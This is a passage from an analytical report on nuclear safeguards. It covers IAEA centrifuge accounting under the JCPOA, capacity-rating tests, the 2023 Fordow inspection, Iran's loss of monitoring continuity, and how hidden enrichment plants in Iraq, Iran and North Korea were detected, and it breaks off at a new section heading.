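machines at the start + machines built − machines destroyed = machines installed + machines in storage

Inspectors can check the right-hand side by visiting the plant and the store. The left-hand side depends on what happens in workshops, which could be anywhere in the country. If a state built 1,000 more machines than it declared and hid them, every count at the plant would still be correct. The JCPOA therefore let inspectors follow Iran's centrifuges from the manufacture of their parts until they failed.

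### From the workshop to the scrap heap

The JCPOA let Iran keep 5,060 centrifuges in place at Natanz. Iran had to move the rest to Hall B, part of the main plant there, where the IAEA monitored them continuously. Iran stored their pipes, valves and pressure sensors there too, along with the frequency inverters that supply the current to spin the rotors. A centrifuge cannot enrich uranium without this equipment. To use a stored centrifuge again, Iran would have had to get it past the monitoring in Hall B and then rebuild the cascade in a plant that inspectors could enter every day.

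Iran also had to disable some machines where they stood. At the smaller pilot plant at Natanz, it had to take the rotors out of one cascade and inject epoxy resin into the pipes. The main text of the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) allowed 1,044 IR-1s at Fordow, in six cascades in one wing, but no uranium. Two of these cascades were to produce stable isotopes, which are not radioactive, and the other four were to stand idle, without the pipework that links cascades. Iran had to clear everything from the other wing, including the blocks the machines had stood on.

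Centrifuges break often enough that the agreement needed a rule for spares. Iran could replace a failed machine with a stored one of the same type, but the IAEA first had to confirm that the old one had failed. Without that check, an operator could remove a working machine, call it broken and install a spare. Inspectors would still count 5,060 machines in the hall, even though a working one was missing.

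Iran had to use its stored IR-1s before making new ones. Once the stock fell to 500, Iran could resume production, but it could build no more machines each month than failed in an average month, and the stock could not rise above 500 again.

Inspectors also watched the manufacture of rotor tubes and bellows, the thin, flexible joints between the sections of a rotor. Every centrifuge needs a rotor, and rotors are among the hardest parts to make. Iran had to give the IAEA an inventory of all its rotor tubes and bellows, including those inside assembled centrifuges, and report every change. Inspectors could number and count the items. Iran also had to declare every place that made these parts and the equipment used there, such as the machines that shape metal tubes or wind carbon fibre. The IAEA could then monitor that equipment continuously.

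The timetable for newer models shows how important the negotiators considered rotors. From the end of the eighth year, Iran could build up to 200 IR-6 and 200 IR-8 centrifuges a year, but it could not fit rotors to them until after the tenth year.

Iran could also have used research to get around the limit, because a test cascade could become a production cascade. For ten years, Iran was allowed to test only four of its newer centrifuge models with uranium. When it tested IR-6 and IR-8 cascades, it had to mix the enriched and depleted gas back together through welded pipes, so the tests left no enriched uranium to collect.

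The IAEA estimated in 2023 that monitoring the JCPOA, together with its work under the Additional Protocol, cost €9.8 million a year. Contributions from outside its regular budget covered €4.3 million of that.

Counting cascades is quicker than counting machines, but it can miss an increase. In December 2022, long after it had abandoned the limits, Iran finished adding 120 IR-1s to some of the 30 cascades that the JCPOA had allowed at Natanz, which left the number of those cascades unchanged. Iran had also installed many new cascades, and in May 2023 the IAEA counted 64 at the main Natanz plant. It found that 28 were made up of newer models and that Iran was feeding uranium into 50.

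### Turning a count into a capacity

A limit on the number of machines limits a plant's capacity only if the machines are alike. The main text of the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* refers to a "total installed uranium enrichment capacity of 5060 IR-1 centrifuges", which makes the IR-1 a unit of capacity. This was simple while Iran enriched only with IR-1s. But Iran was to start phasing them out after ten years, and the parties would then need a way to convert the capacity of newer machines into IR-1s.

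They agreed on a method two days before the limits took effect. EEAS's *Procedure to determine the SWU attribution to the IR-1, IR-2m and IR-4* (2016), a Joint Commission paper posted by the European Union's diplomatic service, rates the IR-1 at 1.0 SWU a year "based on historic experience", without a test. This matches Boyer's estimate and is well below Glaser's, so it reflects how well Iran had run its machines. If Iran learned to get twice as much enrichment from each machine, its real capacity would double but the official figure would stay the same.

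The Joint Commission wanted the capacity of the IR-2m and IR-4 to be measured. The IAEA would choose a cascade at random, and Iran would run it on natural uranium at a constant flow for nine hours, then collect everything that came out for the next three hours. Iran and the IAEA would both weigh the product and the tails, and each would analyse half of the material. They would do this at the feed rate that Iran had declared as normal and at rates 15% higher and 15% lower, then repeat all three tests on the same cascade. The official capacity would be the average of the two results at the normal rate.

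The calculation uses the formula for separative work. In an invented example, a cascade of 164 machines produces 62 g of uranium at 3.5% and 554 g of tails at 0.40% in three hours. The feed must have been 616 g at 0.711%.

| Stream | Uranium | Value per kilogram | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.062 kg | 3.085 | 0.191 |
| Tails | 0.554 kg | 5.473 | 3.032 |
| Feed | 0.616 kg | 4.869 | 2.999 |

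The separative work is 0.191 + 3.032 − 2.999, or 0.224 SWU. A year has 2,920 three-hour periods, so the cascade performs about 654 SWU a year, or about 4.0 per machine. The result is a small difference between two large numbers, so small errors matter. If the laboratory measured the tails at 0.404% instead of 0.400%, the result would fall to 3.9 SWU per machine. That is still accurate enough for this purpose, and a mass spectrometer should do better.

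A greater risk is that the operator would run the machines below capacity during the test. The EEAS paper ties the number of additional cascades to the measurement, so a low result would let Iran install more cascades. Under a ceiling of 5,060 SWU, Iran could have seven cascades of 164 machines rated at 4 SWU each, but ten if the same machines were rated at 3.

The Joint Commission took some precautions against this. Inspectors could check that every centrifuge was running at its normal speed and that the cascade was arranged as it would be for production. The extra tests at higher and lower feed rates would presumably show whether the declared rate was far from the best one. However, Iran would declare the normal speed and feed rate, and the official figure would depend only on the tests at the declared feed rate.

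The first test that would count was due in the JCPOA's eleventh year, which began in January 2026. Iran had stopped carrying out its commitments almost five years earlier, and its newer cascades were enriching uranium long before anyone was due to rate them.

### What a count cannot show

Even an exact count of centrifuges, converted into an exact capacity, doesn't show what the machines are making, because an operator can reconnect the cascades to enrich uranium to a higher level without changing the number of machines.

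*Defining the Needs for Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Advanced Safeguards* (Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues, 2010) lists three main concerns at plants that make reactor fuel. The operator could enrich uranium beyond the declared level, divert some of the declared uranium, or make extra low-enriched uranium from undeclared feed. A count of centrifuges would not reveal any of these. The standard scheme from the Hexapartite talks of the 1980s addressed the first two concerns but not the third. The IAEA later tried to close this gap with random inspections and the operators' electronic mailboxes. According to Boyer and colleagues, a trial at Gronau in Germany showed that this approach was practical.

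Inspectors generally have to enter the cascade hall to find out how the centrifuges are connected. In an American paper for the Hexapartite talks, *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981) examined what inspectors could establish inside the hall. They considered 290 combinations of instruments, locations and aims for a plant planned at Portsmouth, Ohio, judged 84 of them practicable, and reduced these to ten candidate strategies. They had not yet established that any of the ten would work.

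The specialists found that radiation detectors and visual inspection each leave something out:

| Method | Highly enriched uranium present? | Low-enriched stock as declared? | Layout and operation as declared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable gamma or neutron detector for measuring an area | Yes | Yes | No |
| Visual inspection | No | Yes | Yes |

An inspector with a suitable detector could therefore check all three. Gordon and colleagues also looked for ways to keep inspectors out of the hall. Plant staff could carry a sealed detector around while the inspector waited outside and tracked its position remotely. An inspector who never entered would not need to give much notice, but Gordon and colleagues thought this might be impractical. They considered such substitutes only for radiation measurements, so someone still had to enter the hall to compare the equipment with the plans.

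To check how the cascades are connected, inspectors visit at two hours' notice and compare the pipework with their reference photographs. The comparison is simple and does not depend on the operator's instruments. Its main limitation is that it shows only how the cascades are connected that day, so its value depends on how much an operator could do between visits.

### How quickly inspectors must detect misuse

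Goldston and colleagues considered a large commercial plant with eight equal units and a total capacity of 4 million SWU a year. If the operator switched one unit to producing weapon-grade uranium and used the other seven to supply it with reactor-grade material, the plant could produce 12 significant quantities a month. With ten days' output of uranium enriched to 5% already in store, it could produce 17.

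These figures already allow for the losses from makeshift connections. Goldston and colleagues used round numbers for the machines' performance and assumed a steady supply of natural uranium. The monthly figures leave out the time the operator would need to change the unit over, which they thought might be only days. They describe the results as a qualitative guide, which seems right, but the conclusion would hold despite a large error. Even at a quarter of the lower rate, the plant would make three significant quantities in a month.

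At 12 significant quantities a month, the first would be ready two and a half days after production started. Detection therefore has to come while the operator is still converting the unit, before any weapon-grade uranium exists. A plant that ships its product promptly also has less on site to feed into a diversion. Goldston and colleagues point out that automatic checks on cylinders would let the operator ship them without waiting for an inspector.

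To detect misuse that early, Goldston and colleagues propose a set of instruments from which the IAEA could choose:

| Instrument | What it would detect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment monitors on each unit's pipes, 24 in all | A change in the enrichment of the feed, product or tails | They reveal little when a unit is shut down |
| Load cells under the cylinders | A mismatch between the uranium entering and leaving a unit | The operator shares control of them |
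| Flow meters under IAEA seal | Gas that flows, or stops flowing, when it should not | Engineers still had to develop them for this use |
| Electronic seals and gas detectors | Somebody opening the pipework | Routine work could set them off |
| Cameras with software that reports only changes | Altered pipework, or people working on it | The view must not reveal secrets |
| Neutron detectors, carried by inspectors or robots | Hidden cylinders of highly enriched uranium | The robots are speculative |

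The first three instruments in the table would detect that a unit had stopped its normal work. But an operator could tell the IAEA that the unit was shut for maintenance, and their readings would then match what inspectors expected. If units often shut for maintenance, inspecting every shutdown would be too burdensome for both sides. The other instruments are meant to detect the rearrangement itself. The gas detectors, for example, would rely on the hydrogen fluoride that forms when escaping UF6 meets damp air. Lasers can detect this gas over distances of more than 100 metres.

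The instruments may transmit only limited data because centrifuge designs are secret. Goldston and colleagues suggest that each instrument might need to send only two bits every six hours, one to show that it is working and one to show whether operation is normal or a person needs to check. An operator would have little reason to object that so little data could reveal a centrifuge design.

The instruments would need to be very reliable. Twenty-four instruments reporting every six hours would send about 35,000 reports a year, so keeping false alarms below one a year would mean fewer than one in 35,000 reports could be wrong. Goldston and colleagues stress the need for few false alarms because inspectors who kept arriving for nothing would lose credibility and disrupt the plant. They propose that the IAEA act when several independent signals agree, starting with an unannounced visit. If the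 operator refused entry, or inspectors found serious misuse, the director general could convene the Board of Governors within hours.

### Fordow, January 2023

Iran's plant at Fordow shows how an unannounced visit works. Under the JCPOA, Iran agreed not to enrich uranium there for 15 years, but it resumed in November 2019. Three years later, Iran told the IAEA that it would connect two cascades of 166 IR-6 centrifuges each to enrich uranium from 5% to 60%. Inspectors confirmed on 22 November 2022 that the cascades were connected as Iran had declared. They also knew that one cascade had pipework that made it easier to rearrange. A few days later, the IAEA told Iran that it would inspect Fordow more often and more thoroughly.

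On 21 January 2023, inspectors arrived unannounced and found the two cascades connected in a way the IAEA called "substantially different". Iran was still declaring that it enriched uranium to up to 60%. It told the agency that it had made the change on 16 January, after inspectors finished another unannounced visit that day.

Iran's failure to declare the change in advance was a violation whatever the change was for. On 23 January the IAEA wrote to Iran that this failure was inconsistent with Article 45 of its safeguards agreement. The agency wants advance notice so that it can adapt its inspections before a plant changes how it operates. Iran supplied corrected design information on 25 January according to the agency's first report, and on 25 February according to the next two.

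On 22 January, the day after the discovery, inspectors took swipe samples at the plant's product sampling point. The laboratory found particles enriched to as much as 83.7%, well above the declared 60% and not far below weapon grade. Iran replied on 20 February that "unintended fluctuations" might have occurred in November 2022, when it began producing uranium enriched to 60%, or when it replaced a feed cylinder. It did not attribute the particles to the new connections.

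Inspectors tested this explanation on 26 February by sampling the product cylinder, which Iran had been filling since November. The IAEA found that its contents were still at no more than 60%, which fits a brief fluctuation. In mid-February there were 19.2 kg of UF6 from this production, so adding 50 g at 83.7% would have raised the average by only 0.06 percentage points. A large amount of more highly enriched uranium would have been obvious, but the samples could not rule out that Iran had collected such uranium in another container.

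Iran then gave the agency operating data at a series of meetings, and the agency compared the data with its own results. On 30 March the agency wrote that the information was "not inconsistent" with Iran's explanation and that it had no further questions at that stage. The IAEA also reported that inspectors had found no sign that Iran had collected uranium enriched above 60%. The agency needed the results of the yearly inventory to confirm that nobody had diverted any. Inspectors had carried out the inventory by early May and were still evaluating the results at the end of that month.

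"Not inconsistent" is weaker than "confirmed". The agency accepted that a fluctuation could have produced the particles, but did not claim to have shown that one did. The evidence probably could not support a stronger conclusion.

Inspectors found the new connections at Fordow within five days, and the agency saw the episode as proof that it could detect and report changes at Iran's plants in good time. That is fair for Fordow, because at the rate the two cascades had been producing, they would have made only about 1.1 kg of UF6 in five days. This would have contained less than half a kilogram of uranium-235, or about 2% of a significant quantity. The misused commercial plant that Goldston and colleagues describe could have made two or three significant quantities in the same time.

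The agency also inspected Fordow unusually often at the time. Under the usual schedule of 4 to 14 visits a year, the average gap is between four weeks and three months. Iran's choice of date shows why the timing of visits matters too. Once inspectors leave, an operator may expect them to stay away for a while. It can't rely on that if they sometimes visit twice in one week and it cannot predict when.

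### How the IAEA lost the count

The unannounced visits at Fordow took place under Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement, which was still in force. Inspectors also had regular access to the plants at Natanz, though no longer daily access on request. They could therefore still count the centrifuges installed at declared plants, but from February 2021 they could no longer check how many Iran was making.

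On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped carrying out its JCPOA commitments. It no longer declared its rotor tubes, bellows and assembled rotors, and inspectors could not check the stock. For a while it remained possible to reconstruct the record later, because Iran and the agency had agreed that the agency's cameras and monitors would keep running and storing data. The agency could not see the data but hoped to recover it. When Iran opened new workshops for rotor parts at Isfahan and Natanz in 2022, the agency installed cameras there as well. At Natanz it finished installing them the day before production was due to begin.

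This arrangement ended in June 2022. Between 9 and 11 June, at Iran's request, the agency removed 27 cameras, the enrichment monitor at Natanz and a flow monitor at a heavy-water plant, and left them in Iran under its own seals. In August, again at Iran's request, it removed its seals from a machine that Iran had once used to shape centrifuge parts. The agency put cameras back in the workshops at Isfahan in May 2023, after its director general held talks with the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation. When it reported at the end of that month, its inspectors had not yet gained access to the recordings.

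By then, the record of rotor production consisted of four periods:

| Period | What the IAEA had |
|---|---|
| January 2016 to February 2021 | Declarations from Iran, which inspectors could check |
| February 2021 to June 2022 | Recordings that inspectors had not seen, and no declarations |
| June 2022 to May 2023 | No recordings and no declarations |
| From May 2023 | Recordings from Isfahan that inspectors had not seen, and no declarations |

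The IAEA thought it might still be able to reconstruct the workshops' output for the periods covered by recordings. Iran would have to hand over the recordings, its declarations and its production records. Inspectors would then check that the recordings were genuine and complete, and compare them with the documents. Even this would be laborious, because it would cover several workshops over more than a year.

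For the eleven months without cameras, inspectors would have only Iran's own account. If Iran declared that it had made 1,000 rotors, they could ask to see all 1,000, whether in centrifuges, in storage or broken, but they would have no independent way to tell whether it had made 1,500 and hidden the other 500. Workshop records and purchases of raw materials could help, but the agency had lost track of materials too. It could not confirm to what extent Iran was making rotors from carbon fibre that inspectors had never monitored.

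Since February 2021, inspectors had also been unable to verify that the surplus centrifuges stayed in storage, or that Iran removed them only to replace failed ones. The two numbers missing from the centrifuge balance come from the stores and the workshops, and an error in either could hide a secret plant.

The IAEA therefore concluded that it could not restore continuity of knowledge about centrifuges, rotors and bellows, even if Iran returned to full compliance. It could only set a new baseline by counting what Iran declared and starting the record again from that day. It warned that this would leave considerable uncertainty, and it could not rule out that Iran had made significantly more of this equipment than inspectors had previously seen. When the IAEA first set out this reasoning in full, in 2023, inspectors could still enter the enrichment plants. They have largely been unable to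 do so since June 2025.

The number of missing centrifuges would not have to be large. The secret plant in Boyer's lecture had 2,900 IR-1s. About 725 centrifuges would have the same capacity at 4 SWU a year each, as in the invented test above. They would fill between four and five cascades, and Iran had 28 cascades of newer models installed at its main Natanz plant by May 2023. Building a sixth more of these machines than inspectors could count there would have given Iran enough for a plant of that size.

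## Finding enrichment that was never declared

A hidden plant has no declared cylinders, pipes or books for inspectors to check, so they have to find it first. According to the US National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, procedures exist to verify declared stocks with high confidence. But a state could still have kept back existing material, produced more in secret or diverted some from its power programme.

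### Why a centrifuge plant is hard to find

Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* calls detecting a secret centrifuge programme "enormously difficult". In a passage quoted in the blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), he compares a centrifuge plant with the wartime American plant at Oak Ridge, which used an older enrichment method called gaseous diffusion. Oak Ridge had 44 acres under one roof and 12,000 workers at its peak, and by 1945 it used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that made enough uranium for one bomb a year, fit in a school cafeteria and ran on a single diesel generator. Kemp put the cost in 2014 at as little as $20 million.

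A centrifuge plant that makes one bomb's worth of uranium a year uses too little electricity to stand out on a national grid. Making that much from natural uranium takes about 4,840 SWU, and modern commercial centrifuges need roughly 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU. The plant would therefore draw an average of 28 kilowatts, about what two dozen American homes use. Cruder machines need more, but even ten times as much would not stand out.

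A centrifuge plant also releases very little. The gas inside is below atmospheric pressure, so a leak draws air in instead of letting UF6 out. Inspectors can swipe surfaces for the few particles that escape, but only once they are at the building.

A reactor is harder to hide than an enrichment plant. It makes roughly one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day of heat, so to make 8 kg, the significant quantity, in a year, it has to give off about 22 megawatts on average. The heat has to go into a river or the air, and the cooling equipment is often visible from above. To extract the plutonium, the state must then dissolve the used fuel, which releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas.

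Even so, a state might hide the plutonium route. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing* explains that krypton from a small secret plant soon disappears into the high atmospheric background. Fixed stations could find such a plant only if they formed a dense network, although many air samples from random places might do better. Syria managed to build what was "very likely" a reactor, a conclusion the IAEA reached several years after Israel had bombed the building.

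### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

The first comprehensive safeguards agreements gave inspectors few ways to find secret plants. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, collects experts' explanations for this. The negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find such plants and report them. They also thought that few states could build everything needed to make bomb material, that governments would not accept inspectors roaming their territory, and that inspectors had no good way to search. Baker notes that the experts give little evidence for these explanations, but the expectation about intelligence agencies certainly proved wrong in Iraq.

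Inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites in the 1980s, while the government ran part of its secret weapons programme in neighbouring buildings. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers there. In late June, a team acting on intelligence photographed lorries carrying away large equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The equipment came from calutrons, machines that separate isotopes by bending a beam of uranium ions in a magnetic field. Iraq admitted in July that it had been enriching uranium. Laboratory analysis of environmental samples also helped to disprove its cover stories.

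Iraq's calutrons took far more space and electricity than centrifuges, yet neither inspectors nor foreign intelligence agencies had recognised the scale of the programme before the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors uncovered it afterwards, using powers that no state would grant in peacetime.

The IAEA responded by starting to use powers it already had, such as taking environmental samples, and by negotiating the Additional Protocol, whose standard text dates from 1997. Besides requiring wider declarations and allowing short-notice visits to declared sites, the protocol lets inspectors ask to see almost any place in the country. At a place the state has not declared, they may at first take only environmental samples. If the samples don't settle the question, they may look around and use radiation detectors. A state that cannot give access must try to satisfy the agency in some other way, for example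 at a neighbouring location.

Inspectors used these powers in Iran before it stopped applying the protocol in 2021. According to Baker, they sampled three suspected sites and found particles of processed uranium at all three, which Iran struggled to explain. The protocol also helped the agency identify past experiments in South Korea and Egypt, which were small and not part of a weapons effort. Baker knows of no state that has tried to build or run a secret plant for enriching uranium or making other nuclear material while under the protocol. This may be because the protocol deters states from trying, but he describes its ability to detect a secret weapons programme as nearly untested.

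### Following the uranium

A hidden enrichment plant needs uranium feed, which a state can divert from its declared stock, import or mine. The 8 tonnes of natural uranium needed for one bomb amount to about 11.8 tonnes of UF6, which would fit in one of the large cylinders that ordinary enrichment plants receive by the hundred.

Declared UF6 is the hardest of these to take unnoticed, because inspectors weigh and sample it. They watch mines and mills much less closely. Full accounting begins only when uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched, and the big producers opposed applying safeguards earlier. The Additional Protocol requires states to report their mines and mills and lets inspectors visit, but Baker points out that states do not have to keep detailed accounts there. Inspectors therefore cannot draw up a material balance. They might notice an undeclared mine, or a declared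 one that is much busier than it should be. But the feed for one bomb would be only 1% of the output of a mine that produces 800 tonnes a year. The JCPOA's monitoring of Iran's ore concentrate went well beyond these rules.

Monitoring also misses uranium that a state obtained earlier. In 1991 Iran imported nearly two tonnes of natural uranium compounds, including UF6, and did not tell the IAEA until 2003. Iran had used some of the UF6 in its secret centrifuge tests.

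After milling, uranium has to be converted into UF6 before centrifuges can enrich it, and the conversion may be easier to detect than the enrichment. Kemp's *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols* proposed sampling the air for the particles that escaping UF6 leaves behind, and modelled how far from a small plant the samplers might detect them. According to *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs*, a 2016 review article, no country or agency had deployed a robust system for detecting secret nuclear programmes in this way, partly because of the cost and partly because a state could take simple countermeasures. The review predicted that long-term verification would depend on other methods.

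### Tracking imports

States that could not make centrifuges themselves had to buy designs and parts, which gave others a chance to notice. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) traces the technology from the Netherlands to Pakistan and then to Libya, Iran and North Korea. In October 2003, American and British intelligence agencies arranged to divert a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later.

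Import records can also expose a false explanation. Between 2002 and 2006, Syria's atomic energy agency bought large quantities of barite, a mineral used in radiation shielding. Syria told the IAEA that the barite was for radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. Syria also stopped the deliveries after the suspected reactor was bombed. These inconsistencies strengthened the IAEA's case against Syria, but only after the building had been destroyed.

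Intelligence agencies do most of this tracking, and they decide what to pass on. Tracking also becomes less useful as more countries learn to make the parts themselves. If a state winds its own rotors from ordinary carbon fibre, there may be no suspicious shipment to stop. MIT News reported that Kemp's study of the history of centrifuges casts doubt on efforts to stop proliferation by controlling access to technology.

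### Natanz and Fordow

Satellite images and intelligence both contributed to the two best-known discoveries in Iran. On 14 August 2002, an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced in Washington that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz. The group described it as a fuel plant. Later that year, the Institute for Science and International Security used commercial satellite images to identify it as a probable centrifuge plant. The source of the group's information is disputed, but it may have been an intelligence agency.

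The IAEA's director general visited Natanz in February 2003 and saw more than 100 centrifuges installed in the pilot plant. Iran had not yet fed uranium into them, so under the old version of Code 3.1 it could claim it did not yet have to declare the plant. The secret imports and tests were clearer violations. Inspectors established those themselves by questioning Iran and taking swipe samples, but only after the announcement had given them a lead.

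Fordow, built inside a mountain, was better hidden. Iran wrote to the IAEA about it on 21 September 2009, and four days later the leaders of the United States, the United Kingdom and France announced that they knew of the plant. Iran had probably learned that they were about to expose it. American officials said their agencies had followed the plant for years. Inspectors who visited in late October found no centrifuges installed. Iran said it had decided to build the plant in 2007, but satellite images showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004.

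The plant's size added to the suspicion. It had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, which at 1 SWU a year each would take more than 40 years to produce a year's fuel for one large power reactor. But starting from uranium enriched to 5%, they could make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb in under five months. The images and the size of the halls made Iran's account of a civilian plant harder to believe, though they could not prove what Iran intended.

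### North Korea from the outside

North Korea joined the non-proliferation treaty in 1985, but its comprehensive safeguards agreement entered into force only in April 1992, according to the IAEA. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and expelled the last inspectors in April 2009. In November 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a hall at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site, with what it said were 2,000 centrifuges. In 2018 outside analysts publicly identified another suspected plant, at Kangson near the capital.

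They were much quicker to spot the newest plant. CSIS, a research institute in Washington, dates the start of construction at Yongbyon to mid-December 2024. On 9 June 2025 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said the building resembled the plant at Kangson. 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025), an analysis of satellite images, puts the new building at about 120 by 47 metres and the one at Kangson at about 116 by 47. It also notes that the new building's pillars suggest a suspended floor, which would protect centrifuges from vibration, and that the two sites have a similar level of security.

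Satellite images reveal the most about an enrichment plant before its roof goes on. After that, they mainly show external support such as power and cooling equipment. North Korea connected the Yongbyon building to the power supply between June and October 2025 and added backup generators and six cooling units, according to Benin Web TV's *Corée du Nord : l’AIEA identifie une deuxième installation d’enrichissement d’uranium à Yongbyon* (2026), which summarises an IAEA report of 28 August 2026.

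*North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* (Davenport, 2026) reports that on 3 June 2026 North Korean state media published a photograph of Kim Jong Un between rows of centrifuges at a plant whose location they did not disclose. The IAEA compared the published photographs with satellite images taken during construction and concluded that they showed the new building at Yongbyon. The agency also found that the building could hold up to 28 cascades on two floors, and that a new annex at Kangson appeared to have been operating since January, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*.

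In its latest assessment, on 18 November 2026, the agency reported another extension. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) quotes Grossi as saying that North Korea had been enlarging the original Yongbyon plant since mid-September and had finished the external work by late October.

The estimates of what these plants can do show the limits of watching from outside. The IAEA could not tell how many of the 28 cascades were complete or how much North Korea was using them. Even the number of machines is uncertain:

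| Estimate for the new plant | Cascades | Centrifuges | Centrifuges per cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert cited by 38 North | 28 | about 4,600 | about 164 |
| VERTIC | 28 | about 9,184 | 328 |

The first estimate comes from 38 North's *North Korea’s Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles* (2026), and the second from Open Nuclear Network's *Jaewoo Shin for VERTIC*, which summarises work published by VERTIC, a verification organisation. The estimates give the same number of cascades but differ by a factor of two on the number of centrifuges in each. An inspector could settle the question by walking along one row of centrifuges. Arms Control Wonk's *A New Enrichment Plant at Yongbyon* explains that North Korea has packed centrifuges more tightly in its newer halls, so the building's size would not show which estimate is right.

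A second expert cited by 38 North thought the plant could make 100 to 200 kg of highly enriched uranium a year. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) reports VERTIC's estimate for the whole country of 90,900 SWU a year, or about 375 kg of weapon-grade uranium. By the formula for separative work, that capacity could yield 470 to 505 kg, so VERTIC presumably allowed for losses. The capacity is about 18 times what the JCPOA allowed Iran, assuming each Iranian centrifuge produced 1 SWU a year.

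It is also unclear how many plants there are. The Korea Times lists Kusong as a third suspected location besides Yongbyon and Kangson. PBS's *North Korea unveils new facility to produce fuel for nuclear weapons* reports that South Korea's unification minister counted four working plants in September 2025, before the new one at Yongbyon was known to be equipped. The analysts' success at Yongbyon depended on knowing where to look and what a North Korean enrichment plant looks like. They would have neither advantage if a country built its first plant in an old factory or a tunnel.

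### Drawing a conclusion about a whole state

The IAEA combines all this information in what it calls the state-level concept. Its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) sets three objectives for a country with a comprehensive agreement: to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared plants, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. Analysts consider how the country could obtain bomb material, given its plants and skills, and decide which steps inspectors need to cover. In Baker's example, if a state probably has no plant for extracting plutonium, inspectors might check its used fuel less often and spend the time at its enrichment plant.

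The IAEA then looks for contradictions between the state's declarations and inspection results, trade data, satellite images and tips from governments. A declared programme might need more uranium than the state reports mining, or a building might have more cooling than its declared use requires. The IAEA can ask the state to explain and, under the Additional Protocol, visit the site. A visit can also corroborate a tip from foreign intelligence, which other governments may doubt because they cannot easily check its secret sources and may suspect bias.

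But the analysts cannot search a whole country systematically. Baker judges that tips from national intelligence agencies "appear to be irreplaceable" for finding suspect sites. The IAEA had about $150 million for verification worldwide in 2022, and it has no independent process for finding hidden plants comparable to its checks at declared ones. It therefore depends on a few governments with their own interests in whom they accuse. When several member states questioned the state-level concept in 2013, the agency assured them that the concept would create no new rights or obligations and promised to treat states with the same type of agreement consistently.

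For a state with only a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA concludes each year, if it finds no problem, that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use. If the state also has an Additional Protocol, the agency can draw the broader conclusion that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use, which means it found no sign of diversion or of undeclared material or activities. The agency says it offers credible assurance, because absolute assurance is impossible. According to Baker, 72 of the 132 states with both agreements received the broader conclusion for 2021, and the agency was still evaluating the other 60. The figures before the pandemic were similar, so cancelled travel was not the only cause of the delay.

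### Whether detection has been good enough

The known cases of hidden enrichment give a rough test:

| Plant or programme | Year it came to light | Who revealed it | Enough bomb material made by then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, several sites | 1991 | Inspectors with special powers after a war, helped by intelligence | No |
| Iran, Natanz | 2002 | An opposition group | No |
| Libya | 2003 | American and British intelligence | No |
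| Iran, Fordow | 2009 | Iran, shortly before Western governments announced it | No |
| North Korea, first Yongbyon plant | 2010 | North Korea | Unknown |
| North Korea, Kangson | 2018 | Outside analysts | Probably |
| North Korea, second Yongbyon plant | 2025 | IAEA and other analysts, from satellite images | Not at this plant |

Inspectors working under ordinary safeguards were not the first to find any of the seven. Inspectors with exceptional powers uncovered one, and the IAEA helped to spot another from space. Inspections alone have a poor record of finding hidden plants, but inspectors did well at proving and explaining what others had pointed out.

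The record looks better on timing. The four cases in Iraq, Iran and Libya came to light before the state had made enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. According to Baker, no state is known to have acquired nuclear weapons while it was a party to the non-proliferation treaty. Some of this was luck, however, because Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost a war before it finished its programme.

The table is also biased because it includes only plants that people have found, so we cannot use it to estimate what share of hidden plants are found. If inspectors, analysts and intelligence agencies together find nine in ten, the seven known cases imply about one unknown. If they find half, there could be seven more.

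Baker gives two reasons to think that few programmes remain secret. A state that builds weapons for deterrence or prestige usually wants others to know, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid. But Israel and South Africa were slow to announce their weapons, and the first reason applies less to a state that has only built an enrichment plant and wants to keep the option of building weapons.

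Inspectors can also look for a hidden plant by tracking the flow of uranium, because the plant may leave a discrepancy in the accounts of one they visit. This approach worked in 1992, when the first inspections in North Korea showed that it had processed more plutonium than it declared, although nobody had shown the inspectors the missing material. The same reasoning would apply to a hidden enrichment plant fed from declared stock. A ceiling on that stock, like the JCPOA's, would also keep the plant short of feed.

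The reply is much weaker for a plant fed with natural uranium. Such a plant would need only one large cylinder of UF6 for each bomb, and the uranium could come from a mine without detailed accounts or from an old import. Monitoring uranium from the mill onwards, as the JCPOA did, closes much of this gap, but only for uranium produced after monitoring begins.

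## Rebuilding the account after inspectors lose access

Inspectors can also lose track of uranium they have already weighed and measured. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, the IAEA inspected Iranian nuclear sites almost daily until June 2025 and had verified all but 8 kg of Iran's most highly enriched uranium. By mid-November 2026, inspectors had not seen any of that uranium for 17 months.

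### How the inspections ended

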